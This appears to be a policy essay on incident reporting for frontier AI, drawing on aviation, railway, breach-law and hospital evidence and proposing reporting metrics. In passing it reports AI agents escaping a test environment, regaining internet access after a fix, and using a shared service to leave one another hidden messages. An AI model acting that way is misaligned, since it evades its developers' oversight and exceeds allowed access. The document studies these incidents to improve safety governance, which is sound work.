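Insurance could give AI developers a financial stake in one another's safety. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, and Trout discloses a research post there in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). They may be right, but the company could benefit if AI insurance became more common.

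In the model above, a mutual raises *L* because each member helps pay for the others' accidents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how the law could do the same by making developers share liability when one of them causes a catastrophe. Companies would then have a reason to monitor one another, and might set up a mutual to protect themselves, as large American law firms have done despite competing for clients.

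If six members of a mutual insurer split every loss equally, a careless member pays for only a sixth of the damage it causes. The insurer would have to charge risky members more or refuse to cover them, so its reviewers would need access to members' logs and test plans. Rivals would be reluctant to allow this unless the reviewers worked for the insurer and not for another developer.

Six members are also very few for an insurer. A $12 billion loss comes to about $133 million each when divided among 90 reactors, but $2 billion each among six developers. The six might have trained their models in similar ways, so they could all suffer the same failure in the same month.

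Nuclear operators can't easily leave their insurance arrangements, because federal law requires them to carry financial cover for accidents. An AI developer that disliked the proposed mutual's standards could go without insurance. The mutual would probably need a law requiring developers to insure themselves before its reviewers had influence comparable to INPO's.

### Competition law

Rivals that exchange information also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain competition. ProMarket notes that, according to the US Justice Department, exchanging information can break the law even if nobody fixes a price. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may deter developers even from clearly beneficial cooperation.

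There is some evidence that antitrust concerns discourage AI companies from sharing lessons. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. The antitrust agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors might have reassured them, but the agencies withdrew those guidelines in late 2024. But companies that prefer not to share information also have a motive to blame the law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

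The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July, would settle much of this by exempting companies that share information in good faith about certain AI risks. One of these risks is an AI system substantially reducing its developer's ability to monitor or control it, which would probably cover OpenAI's message board. A company claiming the exemption would have to prove it acted almost entirely for security reasons, and recipients would need internal controls on other uses of the information. Sharing prices or costs would stay illegal. The article in Just Security supports the bill, and its writers had advised the bill's sponsors.

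A much more controversial provision of the same bill would let companies agree to delay or limit AI development if they first notified the Justice Department. In September the chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The next month the Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether such cooperation needed an exemption.

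A warning that agents have misused a shared software service raises few of these concerns, because it doesn't limit what anyone can sell. Congress could pass the information-sharing part separately and debate slowdowns later. It did something similar in 2015, when it wrote into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act the agencies' 2014 position that antitrust law should not block the sharing of information about cyber threats.

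### Lessons that attackers could use

A report about a misheard radio call would do little to help someone crash an aircraft, but a report on how AI agents escaped from a test environment may contain working instructions for breaking into computers. Attackers can also use a collection of jailbreaks directly. The Frontier Model Forum intends to share some material with other companies that it considers too dangerous to publish.

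The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each organisation had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 per cent among six companies and 91 per cent among 120. A group of SAFE's size therefore can't safely circulate everything that the forum's six members might share with each other.

Developers can often share the lesson of an incident without sharing the technical details. JFrog needed the details of the flaw in OpenAI's internal service to repair its software, but other developers could have searched their own logs after a one-line warning that agents will use almost any shared service to leave one another messages. The full technical account could go first to whoever can fix the problem, then to other users of the software, and to the public once most users have installed the repair.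 Each delay should have an end date, or a company could cite security indefinitely to avoid embarrassment.

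## Testing whether reporting makes an industry safer

Flying has become far safer in the half-century since ASRS opened. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) credits voluntary reporting with having "significantly contributed" to the safety record of US airlines. Most arguments for copying the system rest on some version of this claim. The claim may well be true, but it is hard to test.

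### What a count of reports measures

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and what share of them people report. Suppose pilots make 1,000 mistakes of a certain kind in a year and report 10 per cent of them, which gives 100 reports. The next year they make only 800 but trust the system more and report 20 per cent, which gives 160. Reports have risen by 60 per cent even though mistakes have fallen by a fifth. If a pilot is punished and the share reported drops to 5 per cent, reports could fall even as mistakes increase.

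The share of incidents that get reported varies a good deal. In surveys of airline pilots, 33 per cent of Europeans and 53 per cent of Australians admitted that they had not reported safety information to their airline, or had reported less than they should. ASRS therefore can't use its total number of reports to measure danger. It can't use the total to measure success either, because a report that nobody acts on counts as much as one that leads to a safer approach route.

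### Why accident rates don't settle the question

The crash of TWA Flight 514 led to ASRS, but it also led the FAA to order airlines to install devices that warn crews when they are too close to the ground. Airlines were installing them at about the time ASRS opened. If fewer airliners then hit mountains, the devices probably explain much of the drop, but no one can say exactly how much. Collision alarms, better simulators and more reliable engines came later.

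*Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance* (Stamolampros) found that accidents and incidents at US airlines were associated with fuel prices, stock market volatility and other economic conditions, possibly because these affect managers' decisions and the state of the staff. Major crashes are also so rare that researchers have very little to count; US airlines had none between 2009 and 2025.

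Some researchers look instead at whether airlines learn from the reports they receive. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from commercial pilots in Europe. Confidential reporting helped airlines learn, but opportunities to learn were lacking, especially when a pilot's poor decision had caused the incident. This gives some support for confidentiality, though learning from incidents does not necessarily prevent crashes.

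### Four railways

The best direct test of the aviation model comes from American railways. In the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), workers report near misses to a neutral body, now NASA, which removes their names. A team from management, the unions and the industry's regulator (the Federal Railroad Administration) then looks for causes and recommends fixes. The system protects workers from discipline for many of the mistakes they report.

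*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed pilot schemes at two freight and two passenger railways for about five years each.

| Site | Change in derailments | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Down 41 per cent (those due to human error, per car moved) | The years before; a similar site on the same railway did not change significantly |
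| 2 | Down 30 per cent (those due to damaged switches) | Months when workers made little or no use of the system |
| 3 | Down 20 per cent, not statistically significant | The years before |
| 4 | Down 32 per cent | The years before; a comparison area fell by 40 per cent |

Site 1 has the strongest design because its comparison site shows roughly what would have happened anyway. Without a comparison, for example, Site 4's managers could have announced that reporting had cut derailments by a third.

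The evaluators at Site 2 could also explain how reporting might prevent derailments. A train that runs through a switch set against it damages the switch. To avoid punishment, crews used to try to repair the switch themselves, often badly, and the next train could derail. Once crews were protected from punishment, they told a manager, who sent someone qualified to fix it. Derailments rose again in months without such reports, and the result held after Ranney and colleagues adjusted for snowfall.

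The evaluators studied only four sites, and they chose what to measure at each one partly by asking staff where the programme had made a difference, which makes a lucky result more likely. Still, the comparison site at one railway and the clear mechanism at another are together better evidence that reporting improves safety than aviation's long decline in accidents.

Of the four railways, the one where reporting had no effect on derailments had the most reports, more than three times as many per eligible worker as any other. A regulator that judged the railways by their number of reports would have ranked it first. Ranney and colleagues suspected that some workers there cared more about avoiding discipline than about explaining what had happened. Its unions also took no part in carrying out the fixes.

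Later results are less encouraging. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found that participating railways only sometimes had lower accident rates than others, and the comparison could not rule out other causes. Reports fell by 64 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic cut train services, so the drop does not measure how safely the remaining trains ran. Multer and colleagues still treat the growth in reports over the years as a sign of success, although many more railways had joined.

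The study also found that only one railway formally tracked whether its fixes worked. Of 232 recorded fixes, about 16 per cent changed the equipment or the physical surroundings. Most of the fixes were measures such as notices, signs and revised procedures, which are cheaper but depend on people paying attention.

Both freight railways left the reporting system after their pilots, including Site 1, where derailments had fallen most. Site 1 worried that a national database would not protect its anonymity, a concern AI developers would recognise. A large freight railway has since tried the system again, but the Federal Railroad Administration's (2026) evaluation examined how the railway set it up, not whether accidents fell.

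### Compulsory reports of data breaches

Laws on data breaches offer a test of compulsory reporting. Between 2003 and 2018, every US state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when their personal data had been exposed. The laws' timing and provisions varied, so researchers can compare the states.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses staggered synthetic control. For each state that adopted a provision, this method combines other states into a weighted average whose rate of identity theft reports closely matched that state's rate before adoption. The difference between the two rates after the provision takes effect is its estimated effect.

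| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | Down 5.6 per cent |
| Duty to notify a state regulator as well | Down 9.6 per cent |
| A fixed deadline for notification | Down 9.3 per cent |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | Up 4.9 per cent |

The second row is the most relevant to AI because it suggests that a report does more good when it reaches someone with the expertise and power to respond. The last row is a reason not to require reports of everything. Kesari considers whether the extra notices simply prompted more victims to come forward, but finds no strong evidence that they did.

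Like ASRS totals, these estimates count reports, which may not match how much identity theft actually occurs. The data cover only about 20 years, and the method can't show why a provision worked. The number of breaches also does not appear to have fallen after states passed the laws. Customers who learn of a breach can freeze their credit, so notification could reduce the damage without making companies any more careful. That would still be a benefit, but a smaller one than most advocates of AI reporting have in mind.

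Kesari's study would be hard to repeat for frontier AI. It relies on a comparison with places that don't have the law, but the same few AI developers will fall under the laws of California, New York and Illinois at the same time.

### What hospitals copied

Medicine has tried harder than any other field to borrow from aviation. In 2000 the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital network, arranged for NASA to build it a confidential reporting system modelled on ASRS. England and Wales set up a national system in 2003 that eventually received more than a million reports a year. AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) describes incident reporting systems as ubiquitous in American hospitals, but their value for monitoring safety as unclear.

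To check what hospital incident reporting systems were missing, reviewers from the office of the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) identified harm to patients independently, then asked the hospitals which of those events their systems had recorded. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in January 2012, estimated that the systems captured 14 per cent of the harm to patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospitals made few changes in response to the reports they did get.

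According to HealthExec's *OIG*, staff at the 189 hospitals surveyed reported only two of the 18 most serious events, which had caused permanent disability or death. Staff did not consider 61 per cent of all the harmful events reportable, and they did not report another 25 per cent even though they usually reported events of that kind. So confusion about what to report left more events unreported than any reluctance to report a known type of event.

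A July 2025 follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found a much higher capture rate, but it also counted events that hospitals had caught through other kinds of monitoring, so the two figures may not be comparable. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that reviewers found 299 harmful events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reported that hospitals investigated even fewer events than they captured.

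Legal duties to report harm in hospitals led to few reports, partly because they covered few events. According to *Hospital 'harm events' slip through the cracks, HHS OIG finds* (Early, 2025), only 15 of 94 events that hospitals had captured had to be reported to federal or state authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that few events reached those authorities. Clear categories don't guarantee reports either. According to a title listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, nursing homes failed to report 43 per cent of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay.

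The rate of harm seems to have changed little. The inspector general's first national study, published in 2010, found that more than one in four Medicare patients suffered harm in hospital. The inspector general's figure for October 2018 was 25 per cent. The comparison is loose because patients and methods may have differed, but it gives no sign that a decade of near-universal reporting systems made hospitals much safer.

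Carl Macrae, who studies safety in aviation and healthcare, wrote in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that healthcare had copied aviation's practice of collecting reports but neglected much of what aviation does with them. Hospitals encouraged staff to report everything, which buried new and surprising events under familiar ones, and managers then treated the totals as a measure of performance. In aviation, a report is mainly a prompt for experienced people to investigate and make sure that somebody makes a change.

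Medicine is a hard test of the aviation model because sick people often get worse whatever the staff do, so a nurse may not recognise an event as harm caused by treatment. A pilot who lands at the wrong airport can easily tell that something has gone wrong. AI developers have a similar difficulty to medical staff, because an agent's odd behaviour can look like ordinary problem-solving. The staff who saw OpenAI's agents passing notes in June 2026 were in a position more like the nurse's than the pilot's.

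Staff who report and hear nothing back may also stop reporting. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) argues that voluntary reporting in aviation works only if people believe it will bring a meaningful response. A hospital that collects thousands of reports but changes little teaches its staff not to expect one.

### The collision near Reagan airport

Even the aviation industry can collect good data and then fail to use it. On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter on a training flight collided with a regional airliner that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

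The helicopter was using a route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. In its preliminary report that March, the NTSB counted how often airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024:

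- in 15,214 cases they were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically;
- in 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

The larger number is less alarming than it sounds, because airliners made more than 944,000 take-offs and landings there in that period, and controllers can legally let aircraft pass quite close if the pilots can see each other. The 85 cases are much more alarming, at about two a month for more than three years at an airport a few miles from the FAA's headquarters.

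The NTSB also reviewed voluntary safety reports and FAA data going back to 2011. The reporting programmes had recorded the main features of the accident years before it happened. On average, a helicopter had set off an airliner's collision alarm at least once a month. Two-thirds of these cases happened at night, and in more than half the helicopter may have been above its permitted altitude.

In January 2026 the board concluded that the FAA had caused the accident by placing the helicopter route so close to the runway's approach path, failing to regularly review the route and the available data, and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. It also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid one another.

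The FAA had already used pooled airline data to change routes near San Francisco Bay, so it had the tools to do better near Washington. But nobody had to analyse the helicopter encounters there by a set date or explain a decision to leave the route unchanged. The FAA was in much the same position before the crash of Flight 514, when it had letters but no system for collecting reports. Fifty years later it had several such systems, and the warnings still did not lead to a change in time.

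The reports did help investigators establish what the FAA could have known. But a new AI reporting office could receive excellent reports and still fail to prevent any incidents. Its staff would need a duty to look for patterns, and someone with power over developers would need a duty to respond to what the staff found.

### What public AI databases have collected

Aviation inspired the AI Incident Database, but volunteers build it mostly from news stories. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the database's 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports as of March 2025. They wanted to know what happens after an AI system causes harm, particularly whether the companies responsible say anything useful.

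Since 2023 the database's editors have marked reports that contain an official response from the system's developer or the organisation using it. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports marked this way, which covered 48 incidents, and found that about 97 per cent did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or politicians. Others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame a customer or supplier.

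Only five reports were official responses that companies had volunteered. They included Microsoft's statement about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and a security firm's account of how its robot had hit a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they had learned or what they would change.

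Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and used the system in about 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those marked as having a response. Tentative evidence suggested that companies respond more seriously to organisations than to individuals. Microsoft opened an investigation within a month after one of its systems harmed an organisation, but responded to users of its chatbot Tay with a blog post.

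These figures cover only incidents that journalists reported or volunteers submitted, mostly in English, so they can't show how often AI companies respond in general. They also predate OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 disclosures about their agents' break-ins, which gave far more detail than any of the five responses. Developers can explain a failure when they want to, or when a victim has already gone public.

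Wei and Heim think the public AI databases have suffered from a lack of industry support, noting that most of the top contributors come from civil society. They contrast this with a directory of dam failures that draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional bodies. The AI databases are useful for showing what kinds of harm exist, but they mostly haven't tested the aviation model, because the people who know why a system failed have rarely taken part.

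### Four measures for an AI system

Serious AI incidents will probably be too few to show whether a reporting system is making them rarer, which is the obvious test of such a system. Suppose ten serious incidents happen in one year and six the next. If the underlying risk had not changed, and each of the 16 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, the second year would have six or fewer about 23 per cent of the time. Better monitoring could also raise the number of recorded incidents while making everyone safer.

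A regulator could get an earlier answer by measuring how well the system finds and fixes problems. The thresholds below are proposals, and a regulator could reasonably choose others, but it should publish its choices before it sees the first results.

| Measure | Result that would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Share of incidents first found by outsiders | Outsiders find more than a quarter of the incidents that affect them before the developer does, or a random check shows that developers had reported fewer than half of their reportable incidents |
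| Delay between an incident and the developer noticing it | More than one in ten incidents in high-risk tests take longer than 14 days to notice |
| Repeat failures | A serious failure recurs at a company that had declared it fixed, or at another developer more than three months after a warning |
| Fixes verified | Independent testers have checked fewer than 90 per cent of promised fixes by their deadline, or any fix for a serious incident remains unchecked |

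The first measure needs the random check because a low share of outside discoveries can mean that nobody outside can look. Examiners could count incidents themselves, as the health inspector general did. If they read the logs of 20,000 randomly chosen agent runs and found 50 reportable incidents, of which the company had reported seven, the capture rate would be 14 per cent, the same as in American hospitals in the 2012 report. But the target for outside discoveries shouldn't be zero. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families found some that staff had not.

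Discovery delays are easy to understate because the figures leave out incidents that no one has noticed yet. An average published in January would omit every December incident that the company didn't discover until March. Regulators should therefore group incidents by when they happened and keep revising the figures for at least a year. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police took 72 days to find, so any figure for July published before late September would have omitted it.

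Counting repeat failures requires agreement on what makes two failures the same. A company could describe one escape as a software flaw and the next as a configuration error, though both happened because agents could reach a service they didn't need. The body that receives the reports, not the developer, should decide whether the failures match. Three Mile Island supports setting the threshold at one serious repeat, because its relief valve had stuck once before the accident and plant staff thought they had dealt with the problem. A repeat should prompt an investigation of the reporting system as well as the company, to find out whether the earlier warning reached the right people.

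The last measure addresses the weakness shared by the railways, the hospitals and the helicopter route near Washington. It should record what kind of fix the company made, since telling agents not to use a service is much weaker than removing their access to it. Testers would then try to reproduce the failure. If testers had tried hard to break out of OpenAI's repaired environment before the company resumed its tests in July 2026, they might have found the route that agents used to get back online a day later.
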